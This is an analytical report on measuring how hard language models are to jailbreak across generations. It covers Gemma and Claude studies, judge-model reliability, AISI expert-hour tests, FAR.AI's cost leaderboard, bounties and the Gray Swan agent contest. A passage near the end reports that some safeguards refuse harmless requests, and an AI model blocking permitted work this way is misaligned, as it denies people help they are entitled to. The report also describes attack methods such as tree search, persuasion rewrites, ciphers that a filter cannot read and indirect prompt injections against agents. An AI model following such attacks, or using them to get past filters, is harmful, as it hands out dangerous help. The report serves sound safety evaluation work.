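| Plain requests, harmful replies | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Fresh search, harmful replies | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
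| Fresh search, all non-refusals | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |

Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable generation on every measure, and Gemma 4 was the least. Someone extrapolating from the small improvement between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 would have wrongly expected Gemma 3 to be less vulnerable than Gemma 2.

The search figures are shares of the attacks left in the grid at the end of a run. The software had already thrown out weaker attacks, so the 33.7% for Gemma 3 is not the chance that a random attempt would work.

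The first version of the paper described the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 as statistically significant. The revision drops that claim because three runs are too few to support it. Gemma 3 had a higher rate than Gemma 2 in all three, but if the two models were equally vulnerable, that would happen by chance one time in eight. Gemma 2's results also varied a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points. The rise is more believable because the plain requests, which involve no search, also show it.

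The cause is unclear. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suggests that the redesign may have disrupted its safety training. But Gemma 4 accepts images too and did best. Google may also have changed its training methods or data. The four models range in size from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, and a more capable model may be able to produce more harmful material for a search to find.

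The overall rate hides differences between subjects. Cybercrime was the biggest weakness of the first three generations, but that weakness nearly disappeared in Gemma 4. However, 52.8% of misinformation attacks still worked on Gemma 4.

### What a user with saved prompts would have seen

A user might spend a few weekends developing attacks on Gemma 2 and save them all. If these attacks perform like the ones from Mitra's search, 19.0% of them will work.

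When Gemma 3 comes out, the user resends the collection. In Mitra's study, attacks from other generations worked on Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. The user would see the success rate fall by about two-thirds or more, and might well post that Google had made Gemma much harder to break. If the user had instead searched for new attacks on Gemma 3, 33.7% of them would have worked, and the user would naturally have concluded that Gemma had become much easier to break.

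The user was more careful than most hobbyists, recording every attack and giving both models the same prompts. The mistake was to develop the attacks on Gemma 2 and then compare the models by reusing those attacks on Gemma 3.

The low replay rates also aren't evidence that Google had fixed the old weaknesses. Attacks found on newer generations rarely worked on Gemma 1 either, with success rates of 4.7% to 7.9%, and Google can't have prepared Gemma 1 for attacks that didn't exist yet. The search fits its attacks closely to one model, and most of them fail on other models, older or newer.

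The effect on a real user would probably be smaller than in this example. Hobbyists tend to share jailbreaks that work on more than one model, while Mitra's search selected attacks only for how well they worked on a single target. Some handmade jailbreaks also carry over completely, like the one that worked unchanged on DeepSeek's new model.

The search also keeps any attack that the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. These mistakes build up in the grid and inflate the rate for fresh attacks. They affect the rate for replayed attacks much less, because the judge assesses a new reply from a different model. Judging error therefore probably explains part of the gap between 33.7% and 6.7%.

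A user could also have noticed the problem by sending many plain requests without jailbreaks. These drew harmful replies from Gemma 3 about twice as often as from Gemma 2. With only 20 requests to each model, though, the user should expect about one harmful reply from Gemma 2 and two from Gemma 3, a difference too small to notice.

Finally, Mitra tested the bare models. People who attack a commercial service may also have to get past filters and avoid account bans, and these defenses can improve even while the model itself gets worse at resisting attacks.

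### Answers that aren't refusals but do no harm

Under the first version of Mitra's paper, a reply from Gemma that neither refused a request nor provided what was asked for would have counted as a successful attack. The crossword bot would be giving that kind of reply if someone asked it for 7 across and it said that crosswords are a wonderful hobby.

By the non-refusal rule, the user with saved prompts would instead have reported no change, because 45.5% of the attacks found on Gemma 2 worked on that model and 44.5% of them worked on Gemma 3. So a tester comparing these two models could have found a large fall in successful attacks, no change or a large rise, depending on whether they replayed old attacks and what they counted as a success.

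The correction left the order of the four generations the same, which is reassuring about the main result, but it undermined another finding. The first version described Gemma 3 as the easiest generation to attack with prompts from the others, because 44% to 46% of those prompts avoided a refusal, compared with 14% to 18% on Gemma 4. However, the same version gave a higher rate for Gemma 1, about 49% to 52%. When Mitra counted only harmful replies, Gemma 3 no longer stood out from Gemma 1.

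The revision still depends on a weak judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Mitra had a much larger Llama model check 52 of the replies. The two judges agreed 96.2% of the time on whether a reply was a refusal, but they often disagreed on whether it was harmful. Their agreement on harm had a kappa of only 0.15, where

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

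A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance matters because two judges who each call 90% of replies harmful at random will agree 82% of the time. On copyright, the small judge called every reply in the sample harmful and the large one called half of them harmful.

A kappa of 0.15 is so low that the exact percentages in Mitra's study deserve little trust. The ranking of the four generations is more reliable, but only if the small judge made similar mistakes on all of them.

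### Three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested newer and much more capable models. Its latest revision covers Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, a point release from September 2026. Anthropic places Fable 5 in a more capable class than Opus 4.8, so it is not a straightforward successor.

Franco tested all three models with 7,826 harmful requests, from fraud to malware, and two kinds of attack. In tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a request, develops the ones that get promising replies and drops the rest, for up to three rounds. In the persuasion attack, the attacking model rewrites the request once, using a technique such as an appeal to authority. It gets no feedback from the target, so the attack is newly written but not adaptive.

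Software flagged possible successes, and five judge models from five companies assessed them. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of the five classified the reply as harmful.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
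| Tree search, replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The combined success rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then tripled in Fable 5.1. Most of the rise came from persuasion, which worked about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5.

Franco also tried fixed templates, such as ciphers and well-known role-play prompts, on the two older models. Of about 47,000 attempts on each model, 0.17% worked on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A hobbyist who pasted in templates like these would have thought both models almost unbreakable, but tree search got harmful help from Opus 4.8 on about one request in twelve. The rates aren't comparable message for message because each tree search can send many messages, but a determined attacker can do the same.

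The models had different weaknesses:

- Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware (26.7%) and on developing exploits for software flaws (21.9%). Both Fable models were at or near zero on these.
- Fable 5's weakest area was misinformation (21.7%), where it did worse than either of the other models.
- Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%).

A tester who used tree search and looked only at child safety would have reported steady progress, with attack success rates falling from 18.6% on Opus 4.8 to 10.2% on Fable 5 and 5.5% on Fable 5.1.

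Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacking model, Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3-32B. The software that guided the tree search also changed. If the newer attacker is more persuasive, Fable 5.1 would look worse than Fable 5 even if the two were equally robust.

Franco argues that a better attacker should have helped about equally with both kinds of attack, but that the gap between the Fable models was enormous for persuasion and "exactly zero" for tree search among attempts that got a reply. However, Franco's own table gives 9.74% and 12.07% for those tree search attempts, so the gap isn't zero. A better attacker could also easily help more with persuasion, which depends entirely on one well-written message, than with tree search, which can recover from a poor one. Franco's other main argument is stronger, because a better attacker can't explain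 why the child-safety rate fell.

Anthropic's tests give some independent support for the direction of the change. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports that its reviewers found the underlying model somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the request looked like an academic exercise. Franco's result is therefore good evidence that Fable 5.1 is easier to persuade than Fable 5, but poor evidence of how much easier. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would have settled how much, but Franco acknowledges not doing so.

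### Which safeguards Franco tested

Franco sent requests through a programming interface (API), and writes that the study doesn't cover all the protections around the models, such as output filters and monitoring. At least some filters were probably on for the Fable models, because Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that filters check every request to them. A blocked request normally gets no answer on the API, because the automatic switch to an older model is off by default there. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the reply is empty if the filter acts before the model has written anything.

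That may explain why Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of Franco's attempts, but Franco doesn't establish the cause. Filters of this kind may not be the only reason, since Opus 4.8 also gave no reply 9% of the time, and Anthropic doesn't list it among the models that return these refusals.

Filters would also help explain where each model was weak. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes filters against cyberattacks, most work in biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. The near-zero rates for exploits and ransomware may therefore reflect the filters more than the model. Psychological manipulation and white-collar crime fall outside those areas, so the success of those attacks depended more on the model's own training.

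Among attempts that got a reply, tree search worked almost as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. Franco correctly concludes that Fable 5's advantage against tree search came largely from declining to answer. But an attacker who gets an empty reply has still failed, so the figures for all attempts better measure how well the safeguards held.

The replies-only figures are meant to isolate the model, but they do so imperfectly. If filters removed the most suspicious requests to the Fable models but not those to Opus 4.8, the figures compare the models on different requests.

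The filters also changed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5.1's filters against hacking also block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Both changes could help explain why Fable 5.1 replied more often, and neither is a change in the model.

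Franco's tests also left out the safety instructions that Anthropic gives its models on claude.ai, its consumer website. Anthropic measured how much these matter by sending plain harmful requests, in seven languages, to the Fable models without their filters. These are the shares of replies that helped with the harm:

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| API, no standing instructions | 3.06% | 5.33% |
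| claude.ai instructions | 0.46% | 0.47% |

The newer model was clearly worse than the older one on the API, but the two did not differ when given the website's instructions. Website users and programmers using the API could therefore have formed different but accurate impressions of the same release. Anthropic's test used no jailbreaks, so the instructions might not remove the gap that Franco found under persuasion.

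### How the judge changes the trend

Franco kept each judge's verdict, which makes it possible to see how the results depend on the number of votes needed for a success:

| Model | One vote | Three votes | Four votes | All five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 did best under every rule, but the comparison between Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 depends on how many judges must call a reply harmful for the attack to count as successful. If one is enough, Fable 5.1 was slightly more robust than Opus 4.8. If the judges must be unanimous, attacks worked on Fable 5.1 three times as often as on Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% of the flagged replies harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%, so the results under the unanimous rule depend largely on Gemini's judgments.

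Even a judge that never changes can distort a trend, because new models write different kinds of replies. Suppose a judge catches a share *c* of the real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures. If the true success rate is *s*, the measured rate is

m = c·s + f·(1 − s)

Suppose attacks on an old model have a true success rate of 20%. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags only 5% of the failures, because most failures are flat refusals, which are easy to judge. The measured rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%. The new model is safer, with a true rate of 15%, but it discusses sensitive subjects instead of refusing. The judge still catches 90% of the successes but now wrongly flags 20% of the failures, so the measured rate is 0.9 × 15% + 0.2 × 85% = 30.5%. The new model therefore looks less safe than the old one. OpenAI's move from refusals to safe completions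 could have this effect.

Harmful replies can also be mistaken for safe ones. Franco read a sample of the Fable 5.1 replies that all five judges had called harmful, and roughly a fifth began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied what the attacker wanted. One declined to help with emotional abuse and then listed the tactics as things to recognise. A non-refusal rate might well miss such replies, and so might a hobbyist who reads only the first line.

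*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods, partly on the GPT-4o-mini replies that Huang and colleagues had used. In Huang and colleagues' test, StrongREJECT missed roughly three-quarters of the 73 real successes, but Mu's scores imply that it caught about 65 of them. Mu ran StrongREJECT's instructions on a different model, a version of Qwen3.8-27B with its refusals removed, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

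A judge's mistakes can also cancel out, leaving its total nearly correct. In Mu's test, more than a third of the replies that JailbreakBench's judge flagged were not real successes, but the judge also missed about a quarter of the real ones. By calculation from Mu's figures, it would have reported a success rate of about 26%, close to the true 22%. On another model the mistakes might not cancel. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that changing the judge can reverse which of two models looks safer. Researchers should therefore have people check a sample of replies from each version, since a judge that was accurate on the old model may not be accurate on the new one.

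For some tasks, testers can check success without anyone's opinion of a reply. In one of Anthropic's tests, an attacking model gets up to 400 calls to a Claude model, with its safeguards on, to carry out a cyberattack inside a closed test system. The attacking model can detect when a filter has blocked it and go back to try another route. A program then checks whether the attack achieved its goal, such as encrypting the victim's files. By this measure, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. This is consistent with Franco's results, in which both models resisted requests for hacking help well and differed mainly on other subjects. But no program can check whether advice on manipulating someone would work, so much of what Franco tested still needs a judge.

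## Expert hours and attacker cost as measures of robustness

A success rate depends on how hard the attacker tries. Franco's tree search stopped after three rounds and Anthropic's attacking model after 400 calls, and higher limits would probably have raised the success rates in both tests. Testers can instead decide in advance what counts as breaking a model and measure how much work that takes.

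Laboratories rate some safes by how many minutes they hold out against an expert with tools, because such an expert can open any safe eventually. A shopkeeper can compare that time with how long the police take to arrive.

The effort needed to jailbreak a language model is a useful measure of its robustness because a pass-or-fail test no longer distinguishes one model from another. By December 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its trends report, its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. A forecaster who recorded only whether experts could break each new model would have seen no change.

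Making attacks take longer also has practical value, because an attacker who has to send thousands of suspicious messages gives the developer more chances to notice and ban the account. Some attackers will also give up. AISI expects dangerous capabilities to get cheaper to build, so less careful developers will eventually have them too. Strong safeguards on today's best models give everyone else some time to prepare.

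OpenAI accepts in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. Its stated goal is to make attackers spend considerable time and effort to find one.

### The 40-fold increase

The best-known measurement of this kind is AISI's comparison of two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on one system and over 7 hours on the other, about 40 times as long.

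The two times measure somewhat different work. The first system fell to a public attack, so the 10 minutes leave out the time spent inventing that attack, while the 7 hours include developing a new one. If the public attack had taken 5 hours to invent, the time needed to invent an attack would have risen from 5 hours to 7, and most of the 40-fold increase would have come from the public attack no longer working.

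Nobody has published how many hours the inventor spent, so the true split is unknown. Stopping public attacks helps a lot, since most attackers would try those first. But a forecaster also needs to know whether new attacks have become harder to invent.

AISI also didn't name the two systems, so readers can't tell whether the second succeeded the first or came from a different company. In its press notice, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government nevertheless wrote that the time had risen "from minutes to several hours between model generations", and called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement". Computer Weekly then reported an increase "across multiple model generations", although AISI had compared only two systems. AISI was much more careful in its own short summary, where it claimed an increase only "for certain models and categories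 of harmful requests".

Extrapolating from the 40-fold increase gives implausible results. Another such increase in the next six months would raise the expert time to about 280 hours, and one more would raise it to about 11,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work. AISI warns readers not to treat its trends report as a forecast.

The comparison is still good evidence that something improved. Davies, who leads this kind of testing at AISI, said that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take his team seven hours to jailbreak. AISI credits the progress to extra layers of defence at several companies. These include new kinds of safety training, faster repair of universal jailbreaks, and real-time monitors such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. AISI found little sign that greater capability was responsible.

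The comparison measured compliance, so it doesn't capture whether the answers were correct or whether a novice could follow them.

### Why one model can be both hard and easy to break

Davies gave times for two other comparisons in his talk. AISI's trends report includes the same kinds of comparison and specifies that the one between providers was about biological misuse.

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
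|---|---|---|---|
| Release date (six months apart) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Subject of the requests, on one model | about 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) | about 30 |
| Provider, among recent models | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |

Changing the subject of the requests made almost as much difference as moving from the first system to the second. A tester who tested one version with biology requests and the next with fraud requests could therefore miss a large improvement, or see one that hadn't happened.

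Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects. Developers build monitors for particular dangers, and a monitor that looks for requests for help with pathogens does not catch other requests. AISI suggests that subjects with few innocent uses are also easier to defend, because developers can block more without annoying ordinary customers. Coverage can be patchy even on a well-defended subject. AISI found that a system answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

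Davies used these differences to explain why public evidence about jailbreaks conflicts so much. A developer can truthfully report in a system card that its new model is very robust, because it tested the narrow set of requests it had worked hardest to block. People on Twitter can then truthfully report that they quickly got the same model to produce something toxic.

This is a persuasive account of many launch-day disputes, such as the one over NeuralTrust's Molotov cocktail instructions from GPT-5. It also implies that a hobbyist can learn only a limited amount from repeated testing. Someone who asks each new model for insults and explicit stories is testing areas where developers have invested less, and could see no progress for years while biological safeguards improved a great deal. If a developer tightened its rules on explicit stories, that hobbyist might see rapid progress that had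 nothing to do with weapons.

The gap between providers has a similar cause. AISI attributes it mostly to how much each company has put into building and testing defences, and which of its products it chooses to protect. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some very recent systems.

Users can cheaply strip the refusal training from open-weight models and switch off any monitors. AISI's experts broke these models about as quickly as the less well-defended commercial systems. FAR.AI's written summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise, though he didn't give that figure in the talk itself. Developers can make a hosted model more robust after release, but they can't repair open-weight copies that people have already downloaded, so an open-weight model that is easy to break today will still be easy to break in five years.

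### Expert testing in 2026

The UK government said the trends report would become a regular publication, but AISI's blog listed no second edition as of 26 October 2026. The most useful newer figures come from OpenAI's accounts of AISI's tests.

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that AISI had needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to help with cyberattacks. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, so the six-hour figure applies to the earlier version. AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem.

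AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before the model's launch in July and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one as testing went on, but AISI expected that more testing would turn up similar attacks.

The seven hours in the trends report were for biological misuse and these two results are for cyberattacks, so comparing them doesn't show that progress has stopped. The GPT-5.6 testers also had help that criminals don't get. OpenAI let them read its monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, and showed them in real time how its filters had classified each message. An outsider would probably have needed longer, but nobody measured how much longer.

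The comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 is not much better. OpenAI doesn't say how much inside information AISI had for the earlier test, and "often within hours" could mean two hours or twenty.

OpenAI also ran its own automated search for jailbreaks on GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip. With the filters' blocking switched off, the best universal jailbreak it found barely reduced the model's success on a set of hacking tasks (83.0%, against 83.6% without a jailbreak). With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks, and after OpenAI made further changes it solved none. This shows that OpenAI fixed that attack, but AISI's expectation of finding more jailbreaks is a better guide to whether future attacks will succeed.

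In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and described it as much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company took steps to block them.

The firms' result is encouraging, especially because they could see which parts of the safeguards had blocked them. But OpenAI described a qualifying attack differently for the two models. For GPT-5.6, an attack passed the first stage if it produced forbidden output on several examples, and OpenAI then tried it on longer tasks. For Astra, an attack had to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the work. If Astra's standard is stricter, some of the apparent improvement comes from the change in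 standard.

Anthropic's summaries are even harder to compare. In June Anthropic concluded that breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". For Fable 5.1, it wrote that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest level on its draft scale. A jailbreak could be universal without reaching critical severity, so the second statement isn't a stronger version of the first.

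### The price of a jailbreak

Expert hours are expensive, and the number needed to break a model depends on the expert. FAR.AI tried to avoid both problems by automating the attacker and reporting the cost in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and built software that recombines them into a wide variety of attacks. They sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under the same conditions.

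FAR.AI counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The cost of breaking a model is what an attacker with FAR.AI's software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how a search becomes a price. If each candidate attack costs *c* dollars to test, and a share *p* of candidates turn out to be universal, an attacker who picks candidates at random will spend on average

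cost = c / p

Suppose it costs 50 cents to test a trick on 20 of the crossword bot's clues, and one trick in 100 gets more than 15 of the answers. Finding such a trick costs about $50. If the newspaper retrains the bot and only one trick in 10,000 works, the cost rises to $5,000.

A search that finds no successful attack can give a minimum for the average cost of a success, but not an exact figure. After *n* failures in a row, we can be about 95% confident that *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is below 3/*n*. If each attempt costs *c*, the average cost of a success is then at least *c* × *n* / 3, which is a third of what the search cost. A failed search that cost $30,000 would therefore support an average cost above $10,000. FAR.AI's method may be more elaborate, but no method can get an exact figure from a search that finds nothing.

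These were FAR.AI's results:

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, probably above $14,000 |

Breaking the most robust models cost at least 240 times as much as breaking the least robust. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the two weaker models, some built from parts that a person could find online in about 15 minutes. It argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class that other companies already defend against. If so, the low cost of breaking Grok reflects xAI's choices more than any limit on what developers know how to do.

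The leaderboard compares companies at one moment, so it isn't evidence of a trend. It could be if FAR.AI runs the same software on each company's next model. FAR.AI intends to add new models and update its attacks, so it will also need to run the new attacks on the old models.

FAR.AI acknowledges that it tested a representative set of attacks, deliberately held some back, and doesn't certify any model as secure. The headline prices are also based on an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

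GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this last assumption matters. FAR.AI estimated that breaking it would cost more than $14,000, but AISI's experts kept finding universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. At $200 an hour, ten hours of an expert's time would cost $2,000. Both results can be true because AISI's experts could invent new methods and see inside the safeguards, and OpenAI had worked to block the attacks they reported before the launch. But FAR.AI's estimate is for an attacker who uses its software to recombine known methods, and a skilled team might well pay less.

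Dollar figures also depend on what a company charges for access to its model, which makes them less reliable for tracking progress. If the company halves its price, an attacker can send twice as many prompts for the same money, so a jailbreak would cost less even though the safeguards hadn't changed.

### Bounties

Few hobbyists can hire experts or send several hundred thousand prompts, but a developer can get better evidence from hobbyists' attempts by inviting them to report what they find. A bug bounty sets a written rule for success and gives the developer a transcript it can try to reproduce, while a screenshot on X rarely provides either.

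Anthropic has had outsiders attack several of its safeguards. Davies's team found attacks on the Constitutional Classifiers, reported them and worked with the company on fixes. Anthropic included a bug bounty in its testing of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. After the model returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, so that researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks for review. If Pliny had sent Anthropic the full transcripts from June, the company could have checked which model wrote each reply, and the public argument might have been shorter.

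A bounty that nobody wins is hard to interpret without knowing how many people tried. Suppose a company offers $20,000 for a universal jailbreak and receives no successful entry in a month. Perhaps 300 skilled people worked on it and failed, or perhaps only three people read the rules and none of them tried. Some attackers may also prefer fame, or keeping a working jailbreak secret, to the money.

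A company can fix much of this by asking participants to register and attack from special accounts. It can then log every attempt, including those that participants would never post, and use the logs to estimate the total hours spent. Repeating the challenge on the next model, with the same prize and the same list of forbidden questions, would come close to the comparison that hobbyists are trying to make.

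Total hours of testing can be misleading, though. A thousand hours in which nobody breaks a model's safeguards is much weaker evidence of robustness if a thousand novices spent an hour each than if ten experts spent a hundred hours each, because the novices will mostly have tried the same tricks. OpenAI's figure of 9,000 hours of red teaming on GPT-5 measures how much testing the company arranged, not how long the safeguards withstood attack.

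### What else changes the hours

Professional attackers' growing skill can hide safety progress, just as hobbyists' does. OpenAI deliberately works with the same red-teaming firms over many launches so that they don't start from scratch. This makes testing more useful for finding flaws but distorts the trend across model versions.

New tools can reduce expert hours much more than practice can. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert with such a tool may need far fewer hours to jailbreak the same model than one working by hand.

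The same problem affects computing time. OpenAI counted over 700,000 chip-hours of automated attacks on GPT-5.6 and about 200,000 for one part of its work on Astra. It doesn't follow that Astra received less than a third as much testing, because the second figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its newer attackers accomplish more per hour.

The best remedy is to attack the old and new models again in the same month, with the same people and tools. Half the testers should start with the old model and half with the new one, because what they learn from attacking one model will help them attack the next.

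Finding an attack takes longer than using it. If an expert spends seven hours inventing a jailbreak and then posts it, anyone can use it in minutes until the developer blocks it. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this by scoring separately how easily an attacker could obtain the technique and how much work and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack. Expert hours also don't measure how quickly a developer repairs jailbreaks. A developer that repairs them within a day may be safer than one whose model takes twice as long to break but stays broken for months.

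**Luck matters.** Each of AISI's published times seems to come from a single search. Suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of work. About 5% of searches will then end within a twentieth of the average time, and another 5% will take more than three times the average. If two systems are equally robust, the chance that the second search takes at least *r* times as long as the first is

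P = 1 / (1 + r)

Luck alone would produce a 40-fold gap about 2% of the time, so it is an unlikely explanation for AISI's main result. It would produce the tenfold gap between providers 9% of the time and a twofold gap a third of the time, so six hours on one model and three on the next would be almost no evidence of a real difference. This simple model ignores the fact that real experts learn as they go, but it gives a fair idea of how large a difference has to be before it deserves attention.

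OpenAI reduced the role of luck in one of its tests of Astra by reporting results for a range of attack budgets. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all *n*. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, a model withstands a single attempt 99% of the time but 100 attempts only 37% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, it withstands 100 attempts 90% of the time. The two models would look almost identical to someone who tried each once. OpenAI ran this test on the model without the surrounding filters, and reports that Astra did better than the company's earlier models.

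**Blocking more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, also raises the number of hours experts need to get past a model's safeguards.** OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledges that they get in the way of some legitimate users. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the biological safeguards on the next model, Astra. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

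## Whether robustness rises with capability

Some people expect later models to be smarter and therefore harder to break. A crossword bot that understands people better should recognize the grandmother story as a ploy to get the answers. It should also apply its rules more sensibly to requests its training didn't cover. If so, companies competing to build smarter models will also make them more robust, and forecasters could predict robustness from scores on capability benchmarks.

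Robustness could also fall as capability rises. A bot that can't read Morse code won't give away the answer to 7 across when someone asks for it in Morse code. A more capable bot may understand the question and reply in Morse code, and if the newspaper's filter is a smaller model that can't read it, the answer gets through. AISI cites such mismatches as a reason a more capable system can be easier to attack. Huang and colleagues saw small models resist jailbreaks only because they couldn't follow the instructions.

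Capability may well help both the model and the attacker. A forecaster needs to know which effect is larger, and how both compare with the effect of safeguards that developers add.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure the link. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on various safety benchmarks. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

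| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −0.43 |
| Resisting strings of optimised text | −0.28 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

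"Safetywashing" means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, which is easy to do with the benchmarks in the first two rows. Jailbreak resistance is not in those rows, and more capable models were slightly worse at it, though Ren and colleagues treat correlations this close to zero as low.

The finding that less capable models looked more robust is now mainly of historical interest, because it comes from early open-weight models. The smallest had half a billion parameters and could hardly have given good instructions for anything, harmful or not, which alone might explain the result.

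### The Gray Swan competition

The most widely cited figure on this question comes from AISI's trends report, which compares models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The comparison has an R² of 0.097, which means that a straight line relating robustness to GPQA scores accounts for 9.7% of the variation in robustness between models. The correlation is the square root of that:

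r = √0.097 ≈ 0.31

Davies described the trend as positive, so more capable models tended to be slightly more robust. But using GPQA scores to guess each model's robustness would reduce the typical error by only about 5%, compared with guessing the average every time. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the more capable of two randomly chosen models will be the more robust one about 60% of the time.

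The data come from a contest that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan AI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models whose names the organisers had hidden. The models acted as agents with simulated tools, such as a patient database or a shop's checkout. In one of the 44 scenarios, the attacker had to make a model acting as a medical clerk reveal another patient's records. In another, the attacker had to make a sales agent charge at least $350 for a vial of insulin that the law capped at $35.

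The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded. Attacks typed directly to the agent worked 5.7% of the time on average, while attacks hidden in material the agent would read (indirect prompt injections) worked 27.1% of the time. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts reviewed appeals.

The organisers then saved 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that weren't in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks, the rate approached 100% for most models. The GPQA comparison uses the average success rate of saved attacks like these, so it measures how often models fail, though almost all of them fail after enough attacks.

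Comparisons between individual models fit the weak correlation between capability and robustness. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities, but attacks worked much more often on one than on the other. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scores higher on capability benchmarks, but it was not correspondingly more robust.

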